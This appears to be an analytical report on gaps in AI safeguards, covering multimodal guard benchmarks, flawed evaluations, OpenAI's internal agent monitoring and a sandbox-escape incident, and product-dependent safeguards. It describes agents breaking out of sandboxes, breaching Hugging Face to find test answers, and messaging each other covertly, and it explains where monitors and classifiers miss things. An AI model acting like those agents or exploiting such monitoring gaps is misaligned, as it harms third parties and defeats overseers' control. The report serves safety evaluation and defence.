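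Either the guard or the model behind it can refuse a request, and evaluations usually publish only the total number of refusals. An evaluator who runs the guard can separate the two kinds without extra work. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed refusal and never passes the request to the model, so every response that exactly matches the fixed text came from the guard. Zhang and colleagues used another AI model to judge which of the remaining responses were refusals.

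In the image condition, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, and GuardReasoner-VL together refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, while InternVL3-8B and WildGuard refused 91. These totals make the two guards look almost equally good, even though GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 requests and WildGuard blocked none. InternVL3 refused all 91 by itself. With no guard, it refused only 75 of the same requests, even though WildGuard had passed everything on unchanged, so the counts of model refusals are less exact than the counts of blocks.

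A guard's share of the refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the guard may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the text condition, Llama Guard 3 produced 81 of InternVL3's 96 refusals (84%), yet the model gave five harmful answers with the guard and five without it. Evaluators therefore also have to test the model without a guard. The table gives those results for InternVL3 and for Pixtral-12B, a less cautious open model.

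| Guard | InternVL3, text | InternVL3, image | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 8% | 45% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 7% | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

*Share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.*

InternVL3 is so cautious that the guards' inability to see images hardly affected the results. Pixtral refused only 14 of the 100 requests without a guard. With Pixtral, WildGuard prevented 45 harmful answers when the requests were in text but only one when they were in images, and Llama Guard 3 prevented none when they were in images.

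A company that tested a text-only guard with a cautious model could reasonably conclude that images were a minor risk. If it later switched to a model like Pixtral, harmful answers to image requests would rise from under 10% to about 60%, but the guard's block rates would stay the same. The original reason for leaving images unchecked would no longer hold, as happened with the exemption on Ariane 5.

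Written safety instructions can have a similar weakness. The researchers gave four commercial models safety instructions called SAGE and sent them harmful requests in disguised text. They then resent the text with an image of it attached, which added no information. With SAGE, the image raised GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers to one kind of disguised request from 7% to 43%. Without SAGE, the image lowered the rate slightly, from 58% to 52%. SAGE therefore reduced the rate by 51 percentage points without the image but only 9 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did worse with the image, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by no more than three points.

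### Evaluations that show the guard too much

Attackers often disguise a harmful request so that a filter misses it but the model can still interpret it. A guard in a real product receives only the disguised request, but experimenters also have the original, and some evaluations let the guard read it. This makes the guard look much better than it would be in use.

Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard both ways, with two models and two kinds of disguise. With no guard, the models gave harmful answers to 39% to 60% of the requests.

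| What WildGuard read | Requests blocked (of 100) | WildGuard's share of refusals | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28 to 30 | 41% to 45% | 25% to 48% |
| The original request | 98 | 99% | 1% |

In use, WildGuard would reduce harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points, but an evaluation that shows it the original prompt gives a reduction of 38 to 59 points. A results table would normally list both as the same guard tested against the same attack.

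The effect can be harder to spot in a defence with several steps, such as ECSO, which asks the model whether its own first answer is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, it describes the attached image, then answers again using the description instead of the image. Each step after the first answer includes a copy of the user's request. When the researchers used the original request in those steps, ECSO reduced harmful answers by 8 to 38 percentage points. When they used the disguised request, the change ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none was statistically significant.

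They had predicted that the original request would help mainly in the step that judges harm. When they supplied it to one step at a time, it made no significant difference in the judging step. In the two comparisons where the overall effect was large, nearly all of the effect they could trace came from the step that writes the new answer. In that step, the model was now answering a plainly worded harmful request instead of the disguised one, and models refuse plainly worded requests more readily. The evaluation had therefore made the attack easier to refuse without making ECSO any better at detecting it.

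The researchers found that careful people could make this mistake by following the published code. The original ECSO program has a single field for the request, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the test collection recorded. A widely used collection of image-based attacks stores the two texts side by side without labelling which is which. The researchers also examined the code of four other projects and found no published result inflated by this problem. Their only confirmed example is their own comparison, where the largest reduction on a commercial model shrank from 63 percentage points to 3.

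The researchers devised their method of dividing refusals after collecting the first data, so they could have chosen an analysis because it gave a striking result. To guard against this, they wrote down two predictions and then tested them on 20 new sets of responses, and both held. When they repeated the comparison of disguised and original requests, the gap changed by a median of 3 points, though in one ECSO test it fell from 23 points to 10.

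### Accepting a modality without judging it

Replacing a text-only guard with one that accepts images may not be enough to catch harmful images. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on three collections of images, and it classified every image as safe. Its accuracy was still 55.8%, 61.9% and 75.0%, because those were the proportions of safe images in the collections. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was zero on all three.

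Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations that include an image, but these tests contained only images. Even so, the results look like those of a guard that never receives the image. The same distinction between processing something and checking it appeared in software testing, where tests can run a line of code without checking its result.

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard, a guard model for text, images, video and audio. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts all four, on more than 210,000 examples with safety labels and written explanations from larger models. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged F1 scores of 77% on text, about 75% on images, 81% on video and 66% on audio.

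*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for the same four modalities that also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard's larger version averaged 82% on text, 92% on images, 81% on video and 86% on audio. The two teams used different tests, so the averages don't show which guard is better.

The averages also hide large differences within a modality. GuardReasoner-Omni's 86% for audio is an average over five collections, weighted by size. The guard scored 98% or more on three of them, 80% on the fourth and 45% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. OmniGuard scored 44% on the English part of MuTox but 88% on a test its developers made by converting written prompts to synthetic speech. A guard can do well on such speech by recognising the words, so the higher score is weak evidence that it can detect harm that depends on how people speak. F1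 also tends to be lower when harmful items are rare, which may account for part of the difference.

Video scores vary even more. Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model that accepts video, had F1 scores of 0.00% and 0.34% on two collections of video without text. On a third, which pairs videos with text, it scored 70%. One reason may be that the first two collections show real crimes and violence, and a model judging whether a user's request is harmful could reasonably classify a recording of a fight as harmless. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 90% and 96% on the same two collections, but its training data included other examples from them.

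Many guards have no scores outside text. The GuardReasoner-Omni paper compares 23 models, and only three have results for audio, two of which are versions of GuardReasoner-Omni itself. The table marks missing results with a dash, which is more informative than leaving out the other modalities.

### Turning images and sound into something else

Developers can extend an older guard by converting inputs it can't process into a form it can. The GuardReasoner-Omni paper tested image guards on video by taking 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counting the video as harmful if the guard flagged any of them. In a ten-minute video, that is one frame about every 38 seconds, so a harmful scene could fall between two frames. The guard also doesn't receive the soundtrack, and separate frames may not reveal harm that depends on the order of events, such as a sequence of assembly steps.

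Developers usually transcribe speech and give the transcript to a text guard. Zhu and colleagues object that this discards tone, urgency and background sounds, but they don't measure how often the loss would change a verdict. If nearly all harmful speech is harmful because of its words, a text guard would catch most of it from transcripts at little cost. A developer who uses this method can claim to cover spoken words, but not everything in the recording.

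A guard that receives a recording directly may still not use the information that a transcript loses. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe FutureAGI's commercial guard for text, images and audio. They wanted it to learn from the emotional qualities of speech, so they created training data by having a speech synthesiser read written examples in different accents and emotions. But each recording kept the label of its written example, whether it was read angrily or calmly, so the guard could not learn from these labels that tone can make speech harmful.

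Protect also has a gap in its data that a list of supported modalities would not show. It covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, which means instructions placed in a model's input to make it disobey its developer or user. The data cover all four harms in text, images and audio, except for prompt injection in images. For prompt injection, there are 5,999 text examples and 5,999 audio examples, but no images for training or testing. Avinash and colleagues say this is because public examples are lacking. The guard might still recognise an injection in an image from what it learned in text, but this can't be checked with a test set that has no such images.

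### Alarms that don't depend on the content

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with nearly 184,000 test items from 37 sources, covering text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. In one part, the researchers removed the content of harmful items but kept the length or size the same. They replaced text with a repeated meaningless word, images with a blank background, audio with silence and video with a blank clip. A guard that responds to content should classify all of these as safe.

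Guard models differed widely in how much masked content they flagged. MultiGuard flagged 90% of the masked text, 79% of the images, 84% of the audio and 55% of the video. Wang and colleagues had rebuilt MultiGuard on a different base model, so these figures may not apply to the original. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged no more than 2% in any modality.

The masked images came from 7,281 harmful items in two collections with published detection rates. MultiGuard flagged about 83% of the unmasked items and 79% when the images were blank, so the harmful images raised the share it flagged by only about 4 percentage points. OmniGuard's larger version flagged about 46% of the unmasked items and none of the masked ones. Ranking the two guards by detection rate would put MultiGuard far ahead, although its verdicts depended much less on what the images showed.

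Training can cause this problem. Wang and colleagues trained a general model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, to act as a guard. Its detection rate on two collections of harmful audio rose from 39% to about 80%. But when they replaced the same recordings with silence, the trained model flagged 96% of them, while the untrained model had flagged none. The training data included other items from the same two collections, so the model may have learned to recognise their format instead of the harm. The trained model flagged only 1% of ordinary spoken questions, so a test that used those as its harmless items would not have revealed the problem.

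The researchers also paired harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions that were typical of known attacks but harmless in themselves. The combinations were harmless too. The table compares the larger versions of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni with the rebuilt MultiGuard.

| Items flagged as unsafe | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni | MultiGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful image alone | 93% | 97% | 99% |
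| Harmful image with text | 44% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful audio alone | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Harmful video alone | 26% | 8% | 98% |
| Harmless image, ordinary question | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless audio, ordinary question | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Harmless video, ordinary question | 5% | 47% | 0% |
| Harmless image, attack-like instruction | 3% | 74% | 84% |

MultiGuard passed every harmless image paired with an ordinary question but flagged 84% of harmless images paired with an attack-like instruction. Its decisions seem to have depended largely on the accompanying text. GuardReasoner-Omni caught nearly all the harmful images, but it also flagged about a fifth of harmless images and nearly half of harmless videos, even when the questions were ordinary. OmniGuard rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the harmful combinations of image and text.

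Those misses occurred even though OmniGuard handled each modality well on its own. Its developers give the example of a person writing that they want to fly and attaching a photograph of someone standing on a rooftop. Neither part is alarming, but together they suggest suicide. On a set of Omni-UBench cases in which the text and image are harmless alone but harmful together, OmniGuard's larger version caught 8% and GuardReasoner-Omni's caught 73%. The average for all the models was 39%. If a service used one guard for text and another for images, neither would see the combination, even if each inspected everything in its own modality.

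Harmful video without text was the hardest category overall, with an average detection rate of 42%. OmniGuard's results are surprising because its developers had reported that what it learned in some modalities carried over to others. When Zhu and colleagues left one modality out of its training, its F1 score in that modality fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. OmniGuard's full training included video, but it still caught only 26% of the harmful clips in Omni-UBench's unfamiliar collection. A good score on one set of videos may predict performance only on similar videos.

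Omni-UBench also gives each model an overall score out of 100 for catching harm, passing harmless content and avoiding the false alarms described above. OmniGuard's larger version scored highest among dedicated guards, at 86.0, despite missing about three-quarters of the harmful videos. Two general models scored higher, MiMo-V2.5 at 91.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.6. The researchers list MiMo-V2.5 at 311 billion parameters and OmniGuard at 7 billion, so running MiMo-V2.5 on every message would probably cost far more.

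### Languages

A text guard receives a request in Swahili just as it receives one in English, so its verdict can still depend on the content. In a language the guard handles poorly, protection should usually be weaker, but not absent as it is with images. As a rough parallel, WildGuard still blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests when they were disguised and hard for it to read. But a guard can also fail completely on text it receives. On one collection of heavily disguised requests in Omni-UBench, both versions of OmniGuard and both versions of GuardReasoner-Omni caught none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them.

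The evaluations of these multimodal guards provide little direct evidence about how well they work in languages other than English. MuTox contains speech in many languages, but OmniGuard used only the English part. The speech that Avinash and colleagues synthesised for Protect includes British, Indian and Singaporean accents but is all in English. GuardReasoner-Omni included PolyGuard, a guard built for 17 languages, in its comparison, but averaged PolyGuard's results by modality and not by language. A high speech score in these studies therefore can't support a claim that a guard works for customers who speak Hindi or Portuguese.

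Translating an English test doesn't automatically fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model translate harmful requests into Classical Chinese, and three open models then gave harmful answers to 14%, 16% and 25% of them. These fairly low rates are unreliable because in about a quarter of cases the first model refused to translate the request, and its refusal went into the test instead. Other translations lost the harmful meaning. One turned the name of a pesticide into a word for a sunshade, and the model being tested replied with information about parasols.

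Someone who reads the language should therefore check that each translated request is still harmful. The test also needs harmless requests in the same language, because a guard that blocked everything in an unfamiliar language would score perfectly on the harmful requests without distinguishing them from harmless ones.

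## The monitoring of AI agents inside OpenAI

AI companies also need safeguards for the agents their employees use and for models still in training. The main concern with these systems is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* reported that the company monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during runs that no such monitor covered. The March figure could still be accurate, because the traffic it measured did not include those runs.

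### What the 99.9% counted

The denominator was the traffic of coding agents working inside OpenAI. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time. It received everything an agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. OpenAI said this traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups and that it was working to close the gap. Processing the extra traffic would take almost no additional compute, but connecting many small setups to a central monitor may take a lot of work. The uncovered traffic is also unlikely to be a random sample, because an employee who builds a custom setup may have an unusual task, and the agents in that setup may have unusual permissions.

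The percentage did not describe

- reinforcement learning runs, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results;
- evaluations, in which the company tests what a model can do;
- internal agents doing work other than coding;
- customers' agents.

The share of traffic a monitor covers also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose 999 agent sessions take 10 actions each, and one session runs for days and takes 10,000. If the monitor misses only the long session, it covers 99.9% of sessions but about half of all actions. Long sessions also carry their own risks because persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes. When some employees tried a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI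 paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories (an agent's full sequence of actions) before restoring access to a limited group.

In March, OpenAI claimed only what it had measured. The post's title limited the claim to internal coding agents, so a reader who shortened it to "OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its agents" would introduce an error by dropping that limit. The company also disclosed the 0.1% gap and its main source, which makes the gap a declared exemption. It published the rate even though some people worry that models could learn from such figures how closely developers watch them.

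The same limit applies to the monitor's findings. OpenAI said in March that it had not yet detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming, but this was evidence about coding agents in everyday use. It gave little reason to expect the same of a model being tested for its ability to break into computers.

### The July incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents escaped their sandboxes while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult evaluation in which agents have to exploit flaws in software. The sandboxes were isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents that escaped reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. An unreleased research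 model drove most of the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved.

A few dates show how long the activity went on before OpenAI stopped it:

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store. They were not supposed to communicate.
- In late May an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access.
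- By 8 July agents in the evaluation had set up a new message board.
- On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July.
- On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring, which tracked the use of accounts and credentials, raised the alert eight days after the break-in. This layer covered different things from the misalignment monitor, so it could still detect the agents' activity when nothing was monitoring their reasoning.

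### Which safeguards were absent, and why

In the "Safeguard coverage in internal evaluations" section of its August account, OpenAI says it had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all internal evaluations. The runs concerned lacked two groups of safeguards.

The first group is the controls around a released product, including the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the harness (the software that runs the agent and connects it to tools), safety classifiers, and "auto-review" models that check an agent's actions. The second is chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI was using on many of its large training runs and on what it calls a significant majority of internal coding agent usage, but not on these evaluations.

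OpenAI said in July that it had run the evaluation without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal cyber capabilities. A classifier that blocks attacks would lower the score, so the company could underestimate what a model might do for someone who bypassed it. OpenAI planned to rely on isolation instead, limiting network access to installing software packages through an internal service.

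This is a sensible reason to switch off a classifier that blocks, but not to leave out a monitor that only reads. An agent can attempt every exploit it knows while another model reads its reasoning and alerts a person. Monitoring might still affect the score if the agent knew about it and held back, or if reviewers stopped runs early. Those are reasons to design the monitoring carefully, but as reasons to omit it they are much weaker than the reason for removing the classifiers.

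Neither the production controls nor the monitors covered the evaluation, so having both gave no protection in these runs, and safety depended heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. The shared gap in coverage was especially dangerous because the evaluation was designed to make capable models attack software.

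Including evaluation runs in the denominator might not have drawn attention to the problem. If they are far fewer than coding sessions, they barely lower the overall percentage, just as the unchecked audio requests did in the earlier example. Only a separate figure for evaluations, 0%, would have shown the gap.

Even within the evaluation, the danger was concentrated in certain tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents stuck on tasks that may have had no solution kept trying, and some turned to increasingly risky methods. Monitoring a random tenth of the runs might have caught this, but a company with limited monitoring capacity would have done better to start with the runs where agents were stuck.

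### How much the absent safeguards would have helped

OpenAI later tested both groups of safeguards. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also ran its auto-review system on records from the incident, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

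The hundredfold difference is a reason not to apply evidence from one setting to another. If a model attacks infrastructure in 1% of runs without the production setup, it might do so in 0.01% of runs with it. A company that had monitored only runs with the production setup could estimate the attack rate correctly for its product but underestimate the rate in its own laboratory by a factor of a hundred.

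OpenAI estimates that its August chain-of-thought monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate warrants caution because OpenAI says that, during the investigation, it used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour in the incident. A monitor refined on a known case should do well on that case. The monitors available in early July might also have done worse than the August system.

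Besides missing coverage, OpenAI had a problem with how concerns were escalated. A team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages between agents were. An alert from a monitor would have made little difference if staff had handled it the same way. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness and says it has written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

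Better coverage of training might have given more warning than better coverage of the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure had become more common as the run went on. A monitor that reported this rise at the time would have given staff weeks to react. This judgement benefits from hindsight, however, because the reviewers knew what to look for.

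### An outside estimate of coverage

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One main aim of the exercise, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, was to estimate what fraction of agents' work the company monitored. They estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for internal Codex coding agents, and found that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when their work began, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

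The 99.2% figure covers a later period than the March figure and counts traffic that was supposed to reach a monitor, so it does not correct the earlier one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), some eligible traffic could still go unchecked because of errors or overload, so the share that the monitor processed may have been lower. The figure for coding agents is still close to OpenAI's. Coverage differed more between coding agents and the wider population, where between 6% and 25% of the traffic was not meant to reach a monitor.

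That wider population was also incomplete. It covered only traffic through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for running models, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. It left out agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine, so nobody can calculate a company-wide figure, however accurate the estimate is for the rest. Suppose the estimate covers 100 units of traffic, of which 85 are eligible. If the research service handles another 20 units, overall eligibility is 71% if none of them are eligible and 87.5% if all of them are. If the service handles 100 units, the possible range is 42.5% to 92.5%.

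OpenAI's two accounts of its training monitoring can both be true, because one is about runs and the other is about rollouts, which are a model's individual attempts at a task. In August OpenAI said it had been monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told METR it had monitored a subset of training rollouts between March and June. Each run contains a very large number of rollouts. A company that monitors 1% of the rollouts in eight out of ten similarly sized runs is monitoring 80% of its runs but under 1% of its rollouts. The dates also matter, since monitoring that ended in June could not have covered a run in July.

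### Wider monitoring from August

After the incident, OpenAI made rules for the populations the March figure had left out. The table shows the scope the company described at each point. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| 2026 | Population | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Internal coding traffic | 99.9% |
| August | Training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Required for all |
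| August | Other tool-enabled use of Astra-class models | Required for all |
| September | Customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools | All |
| October | Reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All |

The August rules cover the runs behind the Hugging Face incident, because the research model was comparable in scale to Sol and the agents used tools. They don't cover weaker models. The October scope has a higher capability threshold than the August rule for training and evaluations, but it also includes runs without tools. The two can apply together, so the higher threshold does not mean that OpenAI stopped monitoring models at Sol's level.

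OpenAI also stopped some work that it could not yet protect well enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of training on models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and held back many research workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard. Pausing a run that is exempt from monitoring is expensive, but it works even before engineers have connected a monitor.

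In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described universal monitoring of full trajectories for internal work on Astra and similar models, and a parallel system for customers' agents. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than Sol. Coverage could therefore rise to 100% while the monitor recognises a smaller share of misaligned actions. However, OpenAI's tests of how easily Astra could be monitored were largely adversarial, and in its other alignment tests Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

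Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it, so their estimates don't apply to the wider scope. A requirement to monitor every run also needs checking against what actually ran, because an engineer can forget to connect a new service.

By late October the system had several stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by a human response. How much protection these stages give depends on how they connect. In the earlier example with two layers, a flag from either was enough to stop an item, so a second layer could only help. But if each stage examines only what the previous one passes on, a dangerous case has to get through all of them to reach a person. Four stages that each pass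 on 95% of dangerous cases would deliver 81% to human responders. Companies accept some loss because people can't read everything, and this loss makes it especially important to check the cases that the first stage discards.

OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents include only problems that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks resemble the planted errors in mutation testing and depend on what the testers think of. An audit of traffic that the monitor did not flag can reveal misbehaviour that nobody anticipated.

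### What a sample of unflagged traffic can show

Suppose a monitor flags 500 misaligned sessions in a month, with no false alarms, and leaves a million sessions unflagged. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers closely examine a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions and find no misaligned ones.

If a share *p* of the unflagged sessions were misaligned, the chance of finding no misaligned sessions in a sample of 3,000 would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% at *p* = 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged sessions are misaligned. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit after a clean sample of *n* items is roughly 3/*n*.

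A limit of 0.1% still allows for 1,000 undetected misaligned sessions in a million, twice the 500 that the monitor caught. The monitor could therefore have missed as many as 1,000 of 1,500 misaligned sessions, a miss rate of 67%. Checking a larger sample would lower the 0.1% limit.

| Unflagged sessions examined, all good | Most that the monitor could have missed | Highest miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
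| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 67% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 17% |
| 300,000 | about 10 | 2% |

These are upper limits, and the true miss rate could be zero. Finding one misaligned session in the sample of 3,000 would raise the first limit from about 1,000 to about 1,600. Auditors can often get a tighter limit for the same effort by sampling more heavily where they expect misaligned sessions, such as among long sessions with network access, and then weighting the results to represent the whole population.

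The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise misalignment whenever they see it. If they notice only 80% of cases, the limit rises from 1,000 to 1,250. If the reviewer is another language model, it may miss the same cases as the monitor, as Yang's pairs of AI judges often did. Finding no misalignment in the sample would then mainly show that the two models agree.

Very rare events are even harder to catch by sampling. If agents had attacked another company in ten of the million sessions, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all ten about 97% of the time. Sampling can estimate how often a monitor misses common problems, but it gives little assurance that the sessions include nothing like the July incident, so companies also need alerts designed for severe cases.

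If another 10,000 evaluation runs never reach the monitor, they are neither flagged nor unflagged, and an auditor sampling the monitor's log cannot select any of them. All 10,000 could be misaligned without changing the numbers in the table. A larger sample wouldn't reveal them, even if it included the entire log.

Finding those runs requires a list from an independent source, such as records of which jobs used the company's computers. An auditor can compare that list with the monitor's log and investigate every job missing from the log. Jeon's release gate needed the same kind of independent count, because missing results could not be detected from the results it had. At OpenAI, the two outside researchers had access to the internal code, the monitor's settings and the documentation, and interviewed about a dozen employees, but they still could not determine the size of the research service.

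### Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios.

An agent can also do harm during an evaluation without breaking into anything. For example, a small, cheap model with internet access could submit a false complaint through a real company's web form, and the model's developer might not find out until weeks later.

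The delay alone isn't enough to tell which stage failed. A monitor may never have received the run, or may have received it and not flagged a completed web form as a problem. Someone may have received an alert and not acted on it, much as a team at OpenAI saw messages between agents in May. Each of these failures would need a different fix, and only the first would be a gap in coverage.

The example also suggests a limit to capability thresholds like those in OpenAI's rules. Such thresholds make sense for threats that require skill, such as breaking out of a sandbox. But submitting a false complaint requires only internet access and a web form, and a rule that exempted weaker models would probably exempt this run. For this kind of harm, it may be better to choose which runs to monitor based on what the agent can access rather than how capable it is.

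A developer could instead suspend live internet access for all its evaluations. If the suspension works, agents can't submit anything to a real website, even if no monitor is reading their work. However, an evaluation without the internet can't show how a model behaves on live websites. A suspension also depends on isolation, which failed in OpenAI's evaluation, so monitoring is still needed.

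## Safeguards that depend on the product and the customer

OpenAI ran its July evaluation without the safeguards used on its released models. Outside customers may also get different safeguards depending on whether they reach the same model through an app, a developer interface or another company's cloud, so testing one route may provide little information about the others.

### The election test

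Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported on a study of how seven AI products answer voters' questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study and, with Gardner (2026), describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

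In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of those from Microsoft's Copilot and about a tenth of those from ChatGPT.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. A developer interface connects a customer's own software to the model without going through the Claude app, so anything Anthropic adds in the app is missing. Anthropic's listed election measures include a banner that directs users to a nonpartisan voter guide, and web search, which lets Claude find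 information newer than its training data. A program that uses the developer interface would not show the banner and might not have search switched on. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, a mistake a model might make without search.

The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the developer interface and the web, and found them comparable. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers the nonprofit compared. If half of Claude's answers had come through the developer interface and 50% of those had been wrong, the web version could have been wrong only 17% of the time and the combined error rate would still have been one in three. About 30 answers from each route would usually reveal a gap that large, but detecting a gap between 33% and 20% would take about 170 from each. The comparison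 was internal, so outsiders can't tell how small a gap it could have detected, but a large one now looks unlikely.

Results from the developer interface would matter even if the app did much better. Other companies build their products on that interface, and a voter who uses one of those products gets the model without the app's additions. In 2024, researchers ran a similar test with about 50 experts and five models. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but noted that the chatbots and many other services rely on those interfaces.

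In NPR's own test, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters pressed them, often by saying they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions for Claude on its website to handle such requests better. Customers who use the model through the developer interface supply their own instructions, so the update may not help there.

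The voter's language also made a difference. In the nonprofit's study, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Some of those refusals may have prevented wrong answers, but they left more Spanish speakers without the information they asked for.

### Exemptions in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Developers also remove safeguards on purpose and say so publicly. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main addition was a set of real-time input and output classifiers, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly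 acceptable uses. Anthropic also uses slower offline monitors to look for whatever the classifiers missed, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards.

The table shows the limits of these measures at launch. Anthropic has since revised the policy behind them, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

| Exemption | Missing or reduced | Still present | Replacement described |
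| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Real-time classifiers | Protections from the previous level, ASL-2 | None |
| Vetted organisations | Certain classifier actions | Monitoring for compliance with usage policies | Checks on the organisation, and the right to switch the classifiers back on |
| Customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep | Offline monitoring, at least in part | Real-time classifiers | None |
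| Models on other companies' clouds | No whole layer, but offline monitoring and the response to new jailbreaks have "some technical implementation differences" | The same classifiers and access controls | None |

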